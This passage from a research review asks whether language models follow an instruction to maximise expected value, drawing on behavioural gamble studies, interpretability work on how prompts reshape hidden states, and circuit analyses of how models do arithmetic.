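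The near-zero β is also misleading by itself, because with the compact table Llama was hardly sensitive to either risk or returns. Its κ was only 0.02, so it would choose an investment with a return 5 percentage points higher only about 53% of the time.

The order of the options can also matter. The researchers showed each menu twice, with the two investments swapped. When the investments were about equally good by the formula, the seven open-weight models picked the same position both times in 42% of cases. That share fell to 14% when one investment offered more return for more risk, and to zero when one was better on both return and risk. If a test of the EV instruction always lists the gamble second, a preference for the second position could look like a preference for gambling.

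Written reasoning did not reliably bring the models closer to EV either. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing, κ rose for all four, but β fell for two and rose for the other two.

### Pricing a game with infinite expected value

Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for prices instead of choices. In their version of the St. Petersburg game, heads on the first toss pays $2, a first head on the second toss pays $4, on the third $8, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible toss adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

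EV = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A risk-neutral player with unlimited money would pay any price to play. With the plain prompt at a temperature of 0, 25 of the models gave a finite price, and the median was $20.

The researchers then changed the game. In the truncated version, play stops after 20 tosses and the player receives 2²⁰ dollars, a little over $1 million, if all 20 are tails. The 20 tosses contribute $1 each. The chance of 20 tails is 1/2²⁰, so that outcome contributes one more dollar:

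EV = 20 × 1 + (1/2²⁰) × 2²⁰ = 21

In the repeated version, the player has $10,000 and plays 100 games, all at the same price of at most $100 each. Another version is about a single game and gives the player either $100 or $10,000. The last version gives the player an occupation, such as nurse or IT manager, but doesn't specify a sum of money.

A model counts as "computationally rational" in this study if its prices are at the game's mathematical limit, which is $21 in the truncated version, $100 in the repeated version and the player's whole wealth when the prompt states it. Huang and colleagues describe their results as evidence about "mechanisms", by which they mean a pattern of answers across the different versions. They say in an appendix that the labels don't describe hidden thought processes, and they didn't examine the inside of any model.

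Each version also came with an "EV-first" prompt. Under this prompt, the model has to calculate the expected value itself ("First, calculate the expected value of this game") and give that value and its own price for the game on separate lines. An introductory passage in the appendix describes the prompt as presenting the expected value to the model, but the template supplies no figure. The table shows how many of the 28 models priced the game at its mathematical limit under each prompt.

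| Version of the game | Plain, temperature 0 | EV-first, temperature 0 | Plain, temperature 0.7 | EV-first, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| 100 plays | 15 | 22 | 13 | 22 |
| Stated wealth | 13 | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Occupation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The same label can cover both infinite and impossible prices, so a few of these models may not have been tracking the EV at all. A price at the limit also isn't necessarily sensible. Someone who pays $100 a game needs at least six tails in a row to make a profit, and so loses money in 63 games out of 64 on average.

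### What the request for expected value changed

The request changed the models' choices as well as the wording of their answers. At a temperature of 0, the number of models at the limit rose by seven in the repeated version and by five with stated wealth. These are net changes, so more models may have switched. It is less clear that the words "expected value" caused this, given how much a new layout changed Llama's risk estimate in Buchanan and Foster's study.

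The results don't fit well with a simple change of threshold, which would make models pay more for every game, whatever its rules. If the request had done this, prices in the truncated game should have risen above $21, but the number of models at that limit stayed at 25. In the original game, the median price at a temperature of 0 fell from $20 to $10, although the number of infinite prices rose from three to five. At a temperature of 0.7, the median rose from $10 to $20. These figures describe the group, so some individual models may still have raised all their prices.

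The remaining explanations are a change of weights and a new computation. In the truncated game, most of the models gave a price of exactly $21 under the plain prompt, which mentions only the rules and the price. These models therefore didn't need a request for the EV to reach $21. Perhaps they added up the 20 tosses or recalled a similar problem from their training data. In the repeated game, the request may have given more influence to a quantity the models could already work out, or it may have prompted a calculation they would otherwise have skipped. The prices are consistent with both explanations.

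Huang and colleagues excluded several models that failed to calculate the game's expected value in early trials, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The 28 remaining models had all passed, so the study can't show whether an instruction helps a model that struggles with the calculation.

The models also write different things under the two prompts. Under the plain prompt they write only a single number, while under the EV-first prompt they write the expected value before the price, so that figure is in their context when they produce the price. One could test whether this matters by asking for a different calculation first, such as the median prize, which is only a few dollars. If prices then fell towards the median, the models would be relying on whatever number they had just written, and expected value would have no special role.

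Another part of the experiment shows that calculating an expected value doesn't necessarily determine the price a model offers. The researchers added the words "Imagine you are a human" to both prompts. In the truncated game at a temperature of 0, this lowered the price for 2 of the 28 models under the plain prompt and for 16 under the EV-first prompt. The separate line for the EV may explain the difference. A model that can give only one number may treat the question as arithmetic and answer $21. Once it has written $21 on its own line, it can name a lower price and still report the result.

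People sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. An instruction that moves a model's prices towards expected value might therefore have a smaller or larger effect on its choices.

### Asking for caution or boldness

Wang and colleagues gave their six models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance that advisers use with clients. Some prompts told the model to play a cautious character, such as a retiree on a fixed income, and others a bold one, such as an aggressive young trader. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 26 with a plain prompt, 15 as a cautious character and 42 as a bold one. On this scale, 18 or less counts as low tolerance and 33 or more as high. The score changed much less for the version without instruction training, from about 28 with a plain prompt to 21 as a cautious character and 31 as a bold one.

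These role-playing prompts clearly change more than wording, but the test can't show whether they change the threshold or the weights. Distinguishing the two would require many gambles in which the probabilities and payoffs vary independently. The plain prompt, which Wang and colleagues describe as having a "risk-neutral tone", is neutral only in that it doesn't mention risk. Models get "average" scores with it, but that doesn't mean they maximise expected value.

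The test is a poor way to study an EV instruction because the same answer can come from maximising EV or from seeking risk. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The EVs are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a model that maximises EV picks the last option. A reckless gambler would also pick it, and the test gives that answer the highest score for risk tolerance.

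Another example from the same paper separates maximising EV from taking risks. One lottery pays $500 with 60% probability and $200 otherwise, and the other pays $1,000 with 30% probability and $50 otherwise. Their EVs are $380 and $335. An EV instruction should lead a model to choose the first lottery, while a request for boldness should make it more likely to choose the second. If "maximise expected value" and "be an aggressive trader" both pushed a model towards the second lottery, the EV instruction would be working as a general encouragement to gamble.

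### Prompting and further training

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach models a particular attitude to risk by putting up to 40 example choices, generated from a chosen utility function, in the prompt. Adding more examples did not bring the models' choices on new lotteries any closer to the target. This is discouraging for prompting in general, but an EV instruction is easier to follow in one respect, because it states the rule outright. With the examples, the models had to infer a utility function from choices that included some randomness.

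Training on similar choices worked much better. The most successful method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to raise the probability of the target's choice relative to the alternative. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the target on 91–98% of new lotteries, depending on the utility function. Perfect agreement wasn't possible because the target choices were partly random. When the model chose among four lotteries instead of two, agreement fell to 73–84%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate questionnaire, the trained models' attitudes differed mostly on financial risks and much less on health, ethical or social ones.

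None of these utility functions was risk neutral, so the results don't show directly that training can produce an EV maximiser. Buchanan and Foster came much closer to testing this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001. On new menus, they measured a β of 0.000087 and a κ of about 1. With the compact table, the untrained model had a β almost as low, but its choices were close to random. The trained model would choose an investment with a return 5 percentage points higher about 99% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the compact table. Llama can therefore choose almost exactly by expected return in a single pass, with no written reasoning, once training has changed its weights. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only affect choices through the hidden states.

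## How an instruction is read and carried through the layers

Researchers have traced how instructions change a model's hidden states through the layers, asking where the model stops depending on the instruction's own words, how many layers a prompt changes and what kind of change it makes. The three main studies used prompts that ask a model to look up a fact, adopt a persona or describe a picture. None tested an instruction to maximise expected value or a choice between gambles, so their findings apply to expected value only by analogy.

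### Where the keyword stops mattering

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) looked for the layer where a model goes from reading an instruction to carrying it out. In each of their three tasks, changing one keyword changes the correct answer.

| Task | Facts in the prompt | Keyword | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange | glyph or fruit | sigma or orange |
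| Quote attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | park or river | jack or ben |
| Letter selection | The word "moonlight" | first or last | m or t |

They used activation patching to copy the keyword's hidden state at one layer from the second version's run into the first's. If the answer changed to the second version's answer, they counted a flip. For layer ℓ and N pairs of prompts,

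flip rate(ℓ) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[patched answerₙ = second version's answerₙ]

The term in square brackets counts as 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

In the earliest layers, copying the keyword's state is almost the same as editing the word in the prompt, so a high flip rate is expected there. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the rate stayed high for several layers and then fell to nearly zero. To locate the drop, the researchers fitted a step function to each curve, with one average rate before the break and another after it. They call the last layer before the break the onset. The drop appeared in every task and model, but the depth of the onset varied.

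After the onset, other tokens already hold the keyword's information, so changing the keyword's state no longer changes the answer. Two further tests support this. Patching tokens that were identical in both prompts never changed an answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token did almost nothing before the onset and began to change answers after it. The keyword's information therefore seems to move towards the end of the prompt at a fairly definite depth.

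The drop doesn't quite establish that the model starts to execute the instruction at the onset, as Pola and Balasubramanian believe, because later tokens could have copied "fruit" without yet having looked up "orange". The researchers also tried two-step tasks, such as finding the value of "color" and then giving its first letter, and the onset stayed at about the same depth. This is expected if the onset marks the point where the model finishes reading the keyword, regardless of what it still has to do with that keyword.

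One could run the same test on an EV instruction by changing "highest" to "lowest" in "Choose the option with the highest expected value". If the options are $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, the correct answer changes from the gamble to the $40. The flip rate would show when the model had taken in the keyword, but not whether it had calculated expected values, because a model that took "highest" to mean the larger prize and "lowest" the smaller one would also flip.

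### A summary of the instruction

In these prompts the facts come before the keyword. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the opposite order, with an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" followed by the adjective. They took the hidden state at the instruction's last token and inserted it into a prompt without the instruction, at a filler token before the adjective. The correct answer then rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The OLMo-2 models they tested had apparently formed a compact summary of the instruction before reaching the adjective.

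Copying the summary from two layers at once often had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. A researcher who patches one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that an instruction's hidden states hardly matter.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information flowed from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models by following the strongest attention links. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. For different instructions, the models used nearly the same heads in the first layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that the summary determines which circuit processes the query. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the summary exists, because they observed the paths without intervening on them.

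If an EV instruction works similarly, its position could matter a great deal. When the instruction comes first, the model could form a summary of it before processing any numbers, and that summary could affect how it processes each probability and payoff. When the instruction comes last, the model has to use the information it has already stored at the option tokens.

### How many layers a prompt changes

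In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how far into a network a prompt's effect reaches. They tested 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general queries. They presented each query either alone or with one of 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message.

Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden states for the same tokens. Let X be a table of the hidden states at one layer without the system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the state. Let Y be the same table with the system prompt. After subtracting each column's average,

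CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both tables, and 0 if the two patterns of relations have nothing in common.

A prompt's penetration depth is the share of a model's layers in which its average CKA, compared with no system prompt, is below 0.95. If average CKA is below 0.95 in 16 of 32 layers, the penetration depth is 50%.

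To justify their CKA threshold of 0.95, Usama and Chang calculated CKA between halves of their data under identical prompts and got 0.997 ± 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their own figures give (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003, which is about 16. The threshold is still far outside the noise, and the ranking of the models hardly changes for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99, so the mistake doesn't affect the main results.

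The averages below are for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
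| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Models differed even more than prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, penetration depth ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

The prompts that reach deepest ask for a style. Among the personas, the Shakespearean actor reached 61.2% of layers and the kindergarten teacher 36.2%, so depth seems to depend on how far the requested style is from the model's usual one. Asking for iambic pentameter changes most of the layers but gives the model no new rule for choosing between options, so a large internal change is not evidence of a new decision rule. If an expected-value instruction changed half the layers, the reason could be that the phrase "expected value" makes the model write like an economics textbook.

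A small change in CKA doesn't rule out an effect on the model's choice, because CKA subtracts each column's average and so ignores any vector that a prompt adds equally to every token. An instruction could add the same "take the gamble" vector to every token, change the model's choice and leave CKA at exactly 1.

The choice of queries also matters. Instructions to refuse dangerous requests barely apply when the user asks for a fact or a story, which may be one reason the safety prompts look so shallow. An EV instruction would probably look shallow on those queries too, so a fair measurement would have to use gambles.

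Usama and Chang found that "You have no restrictions" and the restrictive safety prompts change CKA in almost the same pattern across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. They infer that the two kinds of instruction use the same pathways. But the pattern shows only how much each layer changes, not what changes, so "maximise expected value" and "minimise expected value" could produce identical patterns and still lead to opposite choices.

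### Encoding a prompt without restructuring for it

Even the shallow prompts detectably change a model's hidden states. Usama and Chang subtracted the hidden state without a system prompt from the hidden state with one, and trained a probe to tell from the difference which of the five types of prompt the model had received. The probe was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing, and more than 85% of the time at every layer of the 14 smaller models. They conclude that models encode a safety prompt throughout the network but restructure their hidden states very little in response.

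Part of this gap comes from the tools. A probe can easily find a constant shift in the difference between two states, while CKA removes that shift. The probe may also have learned to recognise the individual prompts, since the same 19 prompts appeared with all 100 queries. Still, the result suggests that a model could represent an instruction to maximise expected value at every layer without ever using it to choose.

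To test whether the layers changed by a prompt affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the hidden states of the five most-changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. They then did the same for the five least-changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the states of the most-changed layers changed the output more.

This is good evidence about formatting. The test used ten programming requests and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In another comparison, based on overlap in wording, models with deeper penetration gave more varied answers across prompts (rank correlation 0.761). Both measures would hardly change if an answer switched from "take the $40" to "take the gamble".

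### Five kinds of map from one prompt to another

CKA measures the amount of change but not its form. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or pictures under two different prompts, such as "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?" They recorded the hidden state at the last token each time. They then looked for a single formula to turn every state under the first prompt into the matching state under the second.

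They tried five classes of formula, each including the one above it as a special case. Here x is a hidden state, a and b are fixed lists of numbers, and c is a single number.

| Class of map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Shifts every state by the same amount |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Rotates or reflects the whole set and changes its size |
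| Rigid with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each rotated axis by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mixes the dimensions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bends the space, using a small neural network g |

Q is a rotation or reflection, D holds one stretching factor for each axis, and M can be any square matrix. To score a map, the researchers applied it to texts or pictures they hadn't used to fit it:

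R² = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error with no map)

Each class's contribution is the increase in R² over the class above it. Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets, translation contributed the most, followed by the affine class. So a new prompt mostly shifted all the hidden states by the same amount.

But a shift can't organise the states for a new task. When a model is counting people, one would expect the state for a picture of four people to be closer to the state for five people than to the state for none. For two pictures with states x₁ and x₂, a shift gives

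(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

and the distance between them stays the same. Rotating the whole set also preserves distances, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number. None of these operations can change which pictures are closest together.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured these distances after each class of map. Axis scaling moved them some way towards the pattern the new task required, but it can stretch the states only along the axes given by the best overall rotation. An affine map can combine dimensions freely, so it can stretch whatever direction separates the counts and shrink the directions in which pictures with the same count differ, such as colour. Affine maps were the first class to nearly recover the structure of the target task, and the nonlinear network improved on them only slightly.

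The researchers also inserted the mapped states into a single layer and let the model answer. In one example, they showed LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, a picture and asked "What is 2+2?", using maps fitted to convert this prompt's states into those of the counting prompt. With a shift alone, the model gave a count, but it answered "two" for six of seven pictures, whatever they showed. With rotation and uniform scaling added, the count depended on the picture, and most answers matched those the model gave when the researchers inserted the counting prompt's own states.

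This example also shows that behaviour can improve before the distances do, because a rotation preserves the distances but can move information the model already holds into a direction that later layers respond to.

An affine map is very flexible, so its results call for some caution. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, M has about 17 million entries, while each dataset contained fewer than 2,000 texts or pictures. Testing on new items guards against memorisation. But a map that works, like a successful probe, shows only that the first prompt's states contained the necessary information. The model itself may get from the first prompt's states to the second's quite differently.

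### What a shift or an affine map would mean for gambles

The step from pictures to gambles is inference, but the algebra is simple near the end of the network. There the log-odds of gambling are roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state h, with weights w. If an EV instruction only shifts h by b, then

(h + b)·w = h·w + b·w

The extra term b·w is the same for every gamble, so this is a change of threshold. If the instruction instead applies an affine map, then

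(hM + b)·w = h·(Mw) + b·w

The model now weighs the contents of h by Mw instead of w. A rotation could also do this, since it is a kind of affine map.

An affine map can't multiply two quantities in the hidden state. Consider prizes of $50 and $100 at two different probabilities:

| Chance of winning | EV with a $50 prize | EV with a $100 prize | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 | $20 | $10 |
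| 80% | $40 | $80 | $40 |

Any weighted sum of probability and prize would rise by the same amount in both rows, so if the hidden states contained only those two quantities, no affine map could produce the expected value.

Suppose an affine map could turn the model's states without the instruction into its states with it, and a linear probe could read expected value (EV) from the mapped states, even for new gambles. A linear probe could then have read EV from the original states too, so the instruction would have given EV more influence at that layer without creating it. If only a nonlinear map worked, a new computation would be more plausible. However, if the original states held the logarithms of probability and payoff, an affine map could rank single-prize gambles correctly by adding them, even if the model had not yet combined them.

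This algebra can't safely be applied to the early layers, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. A shift there can activate parts of a later feed-forward network that would otherwise stay inactive, so a seemingly simple shift at layer 10 could start a new computation at layer 15.

### Single vectors that select a task

Adding a single vector, called a function vector, to a model's hidden states can make it perform a different task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that contained the instruction. They then ran the model on prompts with uninformative text in place of the instruction, inserted one head's average at a time, and measured how much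 the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the 20 heads that raised this probability most.

They then added this vector about a third of the way up the network, with no instruction in the prompt. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks. A constant shift can therefore do much more than move a threshold if enough layers follow it.

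Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors from worked examples of the same tasks. In the main models they compared, only four to seven of the top 20 heads were the same for instructions and examples. Wang and colleagues found that example choices didn't teach models a new attitude to risk, but an explicit EV instruction may work through largely different heads, so it could still succeed.

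Adding a direction for an instruction to a model's activations gives similar results. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that models followed an instruction missing from the prompt about 30% of the time with the direction added, up from about 10%. *SAIF* (2025), which builds its directions from sparse autoencoder features, reports over 30% accuracy by a strict standard. The instructions include answering in Urdu and translating into French, so a reader can tell from the output whether the model followed them. A direction for "maximise expected value" would have to be tested on the model's choices.

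Real prompts don't add the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the hidden states of the same response with and without a prompt that encouraged some trait, such as flattering the user. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They got better results than standard steering with a formula that sets the strength separately for each token:

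steered state = h + α × λ(h) × z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength and λ(h) is a number calculated from the token's hidden state. An EV instruction might likewise act mainly at a few tokens, perhaps the ones just before the answer. Averaging over all the tokens would then understate its effect.

### The same facts under a different instruction

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating a change of weights from the other effects. Each prompt lists three facts about a small network of points: whether an arrow runs from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. The instruction asks about either Fact 1 or Fact 2, but the facts stay the same, much as the probabilities and payoffs do when someone adds an EV instruction to a gamble.

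In one experiment, researchers changed the hidden states but left the written instruction alone. Using a separate set of prompts, they calculated the average difference in hidden states between asking about Fact 1 and asking about Fact 2, then added this vector in an early layer. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B both switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Both still answered correctly on all 512 prompts where the answers were the same. Random changes to the early states altered no answers.

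The researchers then changed each fact and measured how strongly particular attention heads responded. The early shift made two of these heads respond mainly to Fact 2, even though the written instruction was still about Fact 1. Fact 2's share of the heads' total response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

This is close to what a change of weights would look like inside a network, since the same information is available but different parts of it affect the answer. It also shows that a pure shift in an early layer can cause such a change. Restoring either of the two heads to its original output reversed less than 2% of the shift's effect on the answer, so the change was probably spread over many components.

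Looking up a fact is much easier than calculating an EV, but one of the study's tests has some of the structure of multiplication. Mohapatra and Bassett took versions of the two models with extra training on such tasks and asked them whether two arrows were both present. With "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0, the answer is the product of the two facts, so the first fact matters only when the second is 1. They pushed an early head in the direction that signals a present arrow and measured the response of a later head. When the other arrow was present, the response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it was absent.

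Calculating expected value requires an interaction of this kind, because an extra 10% chance of winning is worth more when the prize is larger. But the models had been trained on the task, which involved multiplying zeros and ones, and that is far simpler than multiplying 0.37 by $683.

### A direction for risk

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a steering direction that would change choices between gambles. They had Gemma-2-9B choose 3,000 times between two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one. They estimated the model's preferences from how often it chose each kind of gamble, then fitted a weighted sum of its hidden-state numbers to predict those preferences. The weights served as the steering vector.

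Adding the vector made Gemma more likely to choose risky options, and subtracting it made Gemma less likely to. A second vector, calculated from the difference between words about risk and words about safety, had little effect on its choices. A vector based on words about expected value could also have little effect on decisions.

The four test questions help to show how a risk direction differs from an EV instruction.

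| Risky option | Sure option | EV of the risky option | Choice with the higher EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | Risky |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | Either |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | Sure |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | Either |

An instruction to maximise expected value should make Gemma favour the gamble in the first row and the sure loss in the third, because those options have the higher expected value. A general push towards risk would make it gamble more often in both rows, which would improve its choice in the first and worsen it in the third. If a vector extracted from the instruction had that same effect, it would be a risk direction.

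## How a network multiplies a probability by a payoff without writing it down

Suppose a model is told to maximise expected value and may answer only "A" or "B". To follow the instruction, it must read a probability and a payoff for each option, calculate or estimate their products, compare them and answer with the corresponding letter, all in one pass through its layers.

How precisely the model has to multiply depends on the numbers. A 50% chance of $100 has an EV 25% higher than a sure $40, so a rough estimate is enough. A 37% chance of $83 has an EV of 0.37 × 83 = $30.71, which is less than 1% below a sure $31, so the model needs an almost exact product to rank the two correctly. The best evidence on how models do this arithmetic comes from circuit studies of addition, multiplication and comparison, not from studies of gambles.

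### How hidden states hold numbers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distance between two numbers' states followed the difference between their logarithms much more closely than the difference between the numbers. The states for 10 and 20 are therefore about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. This spacing would suit a model that compares gambles by adding the logarithms of probability and payoff, although Cacioli didn't test how the models represent percentages.

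It isn't clear that models use the logarithmic pattern where it is strongest. In Llama-3-8B, pushing the hidden state along a "size" direction at layer 5 changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as pushing it in a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much.

The stored sizes may also be too rough for the harder gamble. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to read the logarithm of a number from hidden states. In Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on simple prompts and 19% on scientific papers. An error of 2.3% hardly matters when the choice is between $50 and $40, but it is more than twice the gap between $30.71 and $31. The model may hold more precise information about size than this probe could find, because a second type of probe often identified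 the larger of two numbers even when the size estimates were too noisy to rank them.

Models also store numbers in a repeating pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles. On a circle that repeats every 10, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/10, so 7, 37 and 67 share a position and the network can read off the last digit. It can add two numbers by adding their angles:

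cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The helix also affects multiplication, but adding angles gives a sum, not a product, so the models must do something more to multiply. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports very similar wave-like representations in different model families and at different layers. An instruction to maximise expected value therefore only has to make the model use numbers it already represents.

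### Two paths to one sum

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to follow a calculation through a network. Researchers replace the network's feed-forward layers with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then draw a graph of which features influence which others for a particular prompt.

Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer as "near 92", and another added the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for 6 + 9 also activated in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A prompt doesn't need to mention addition for the model to add, so a model might also multiply a probability by a payoff without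 being told to maximise expected value.

Choosing between gambles is more complicated because the product is only an intermediate result. The researchers found a similar case in (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to print "9", but when other features indicate that the expression continues, the 9 also feeds into the multiplication. An EV instruction might provide a similar cue, so that later layers compare the product with the sure sum.

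The model's explanation of its addition, that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, was wrong. The graph showed the same two paths as before. So a model's claim that it multiplied 0.5 by 100 is weak evidence that it did. The graph isn't a perfect record either, since it describes an approximation of the network.

### Why multiplication is harder

The school method for 37 × 83 shows how much a network has to keep track of:

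- Units: 7 × 3 = 21, so write 1 and carry 2.
- Tens: 3 × 3 + 7 × 8 + 2 = 67, so write 7 and carry 6.
- Hundreds: 3 × 8 + 6 = 30, so write 0 and carry 3.
- Thousands: write 3, which gives 3,071.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, a two-layer network got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers first trained it with the written steps and then gradually removed them. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

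A network can multiply in a single pass, but ordinary training may not teach it how. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the usual practice of writing the digits in a single line. When the digits were laid out in two dimensions, a network with only 321 parameters could learn to multiply.

General language models seem to do arithmetic with many partial rules. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama 3 models on arithmetic problems with answers below 1,000. They found sets of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Largely the same neurons mattered whether the problem was written as a bare calculation, a word problem or Python code. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 was the first at which a probe could read the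 answer more than half the time. If the EV of a gamble appeared equally late, the model would have only about a dozen layers left to compare it with the sure sum and choose a letter.

This kind of arithmetic often produces answers that are wrong but close. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. For the harder gamble, a 1.1% error is about 34 cents, slightly more than the 29 cents that separate the two options.

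Whether such an error changes the choice depends on which digit is wrong. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was off by an even number 93% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guesses. Such an error might turn 3,071 into 3,051 or 3,091, and either would still put the gamble below $31. An error in the hundreds digit, such as 3,271, would reverse the choice. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern of even-numbered errors. All five models had an advantage over one that must answer with a letter, because they printed the product and could use the digits they had already written.

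By one measure, 37 × 83 isn't a very hard product. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) calculated a problem's "arithmetic load" by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. The load is 5 × 2 = 10 for 50 × 100 and 4 × 4 = 16 for 37 × 83. Accuracy fell steadily as the load rose, and often approached zero above 100, the load for multiplying two five-digit numbers with no zeros. The second gamble is hard mainly because its EV is so close to $31.

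### A small network trained on expected values

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a network with eight layers and about 10 million parameters on the arithmetic that an EV calculation needs. The training data were a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50 and 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. In the main version, particular probabilities and payoffs appeared about as often as they do in everyday life.

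The researchers then gave the network gambles that people had faced in earlier experiments, written as sums. They took its final hidden states for each option and for the difference between the options, and fitted a regression to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained.

| Basis for the prediction | 13,006 problems | 270 problems |
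|---|---|---|
| Network trained on EV arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Same network, trained with corrupted answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Hidden states of LLaMA-3-70B | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B's own choices | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Difference in EV | 31.6% | 43.9% |

Training on arithmetic can produce hidden states that help predict people's choices. But the regression fitted hundreds of weights to those choices, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. On the larger set of problems, the hidden states also kept most of their predictive power when the network was trained on corrupted answers, so much of that power must come from how the network represents numbers rather than from correct products.

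The results are even weaker evidence that large language models calculate EV, because the regression predicted people's choices and the network never chose anything. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from EV because they miscalculate it. If so, hidden states that predict human choices well may contain a distorted version of EV.

### Comparing two products

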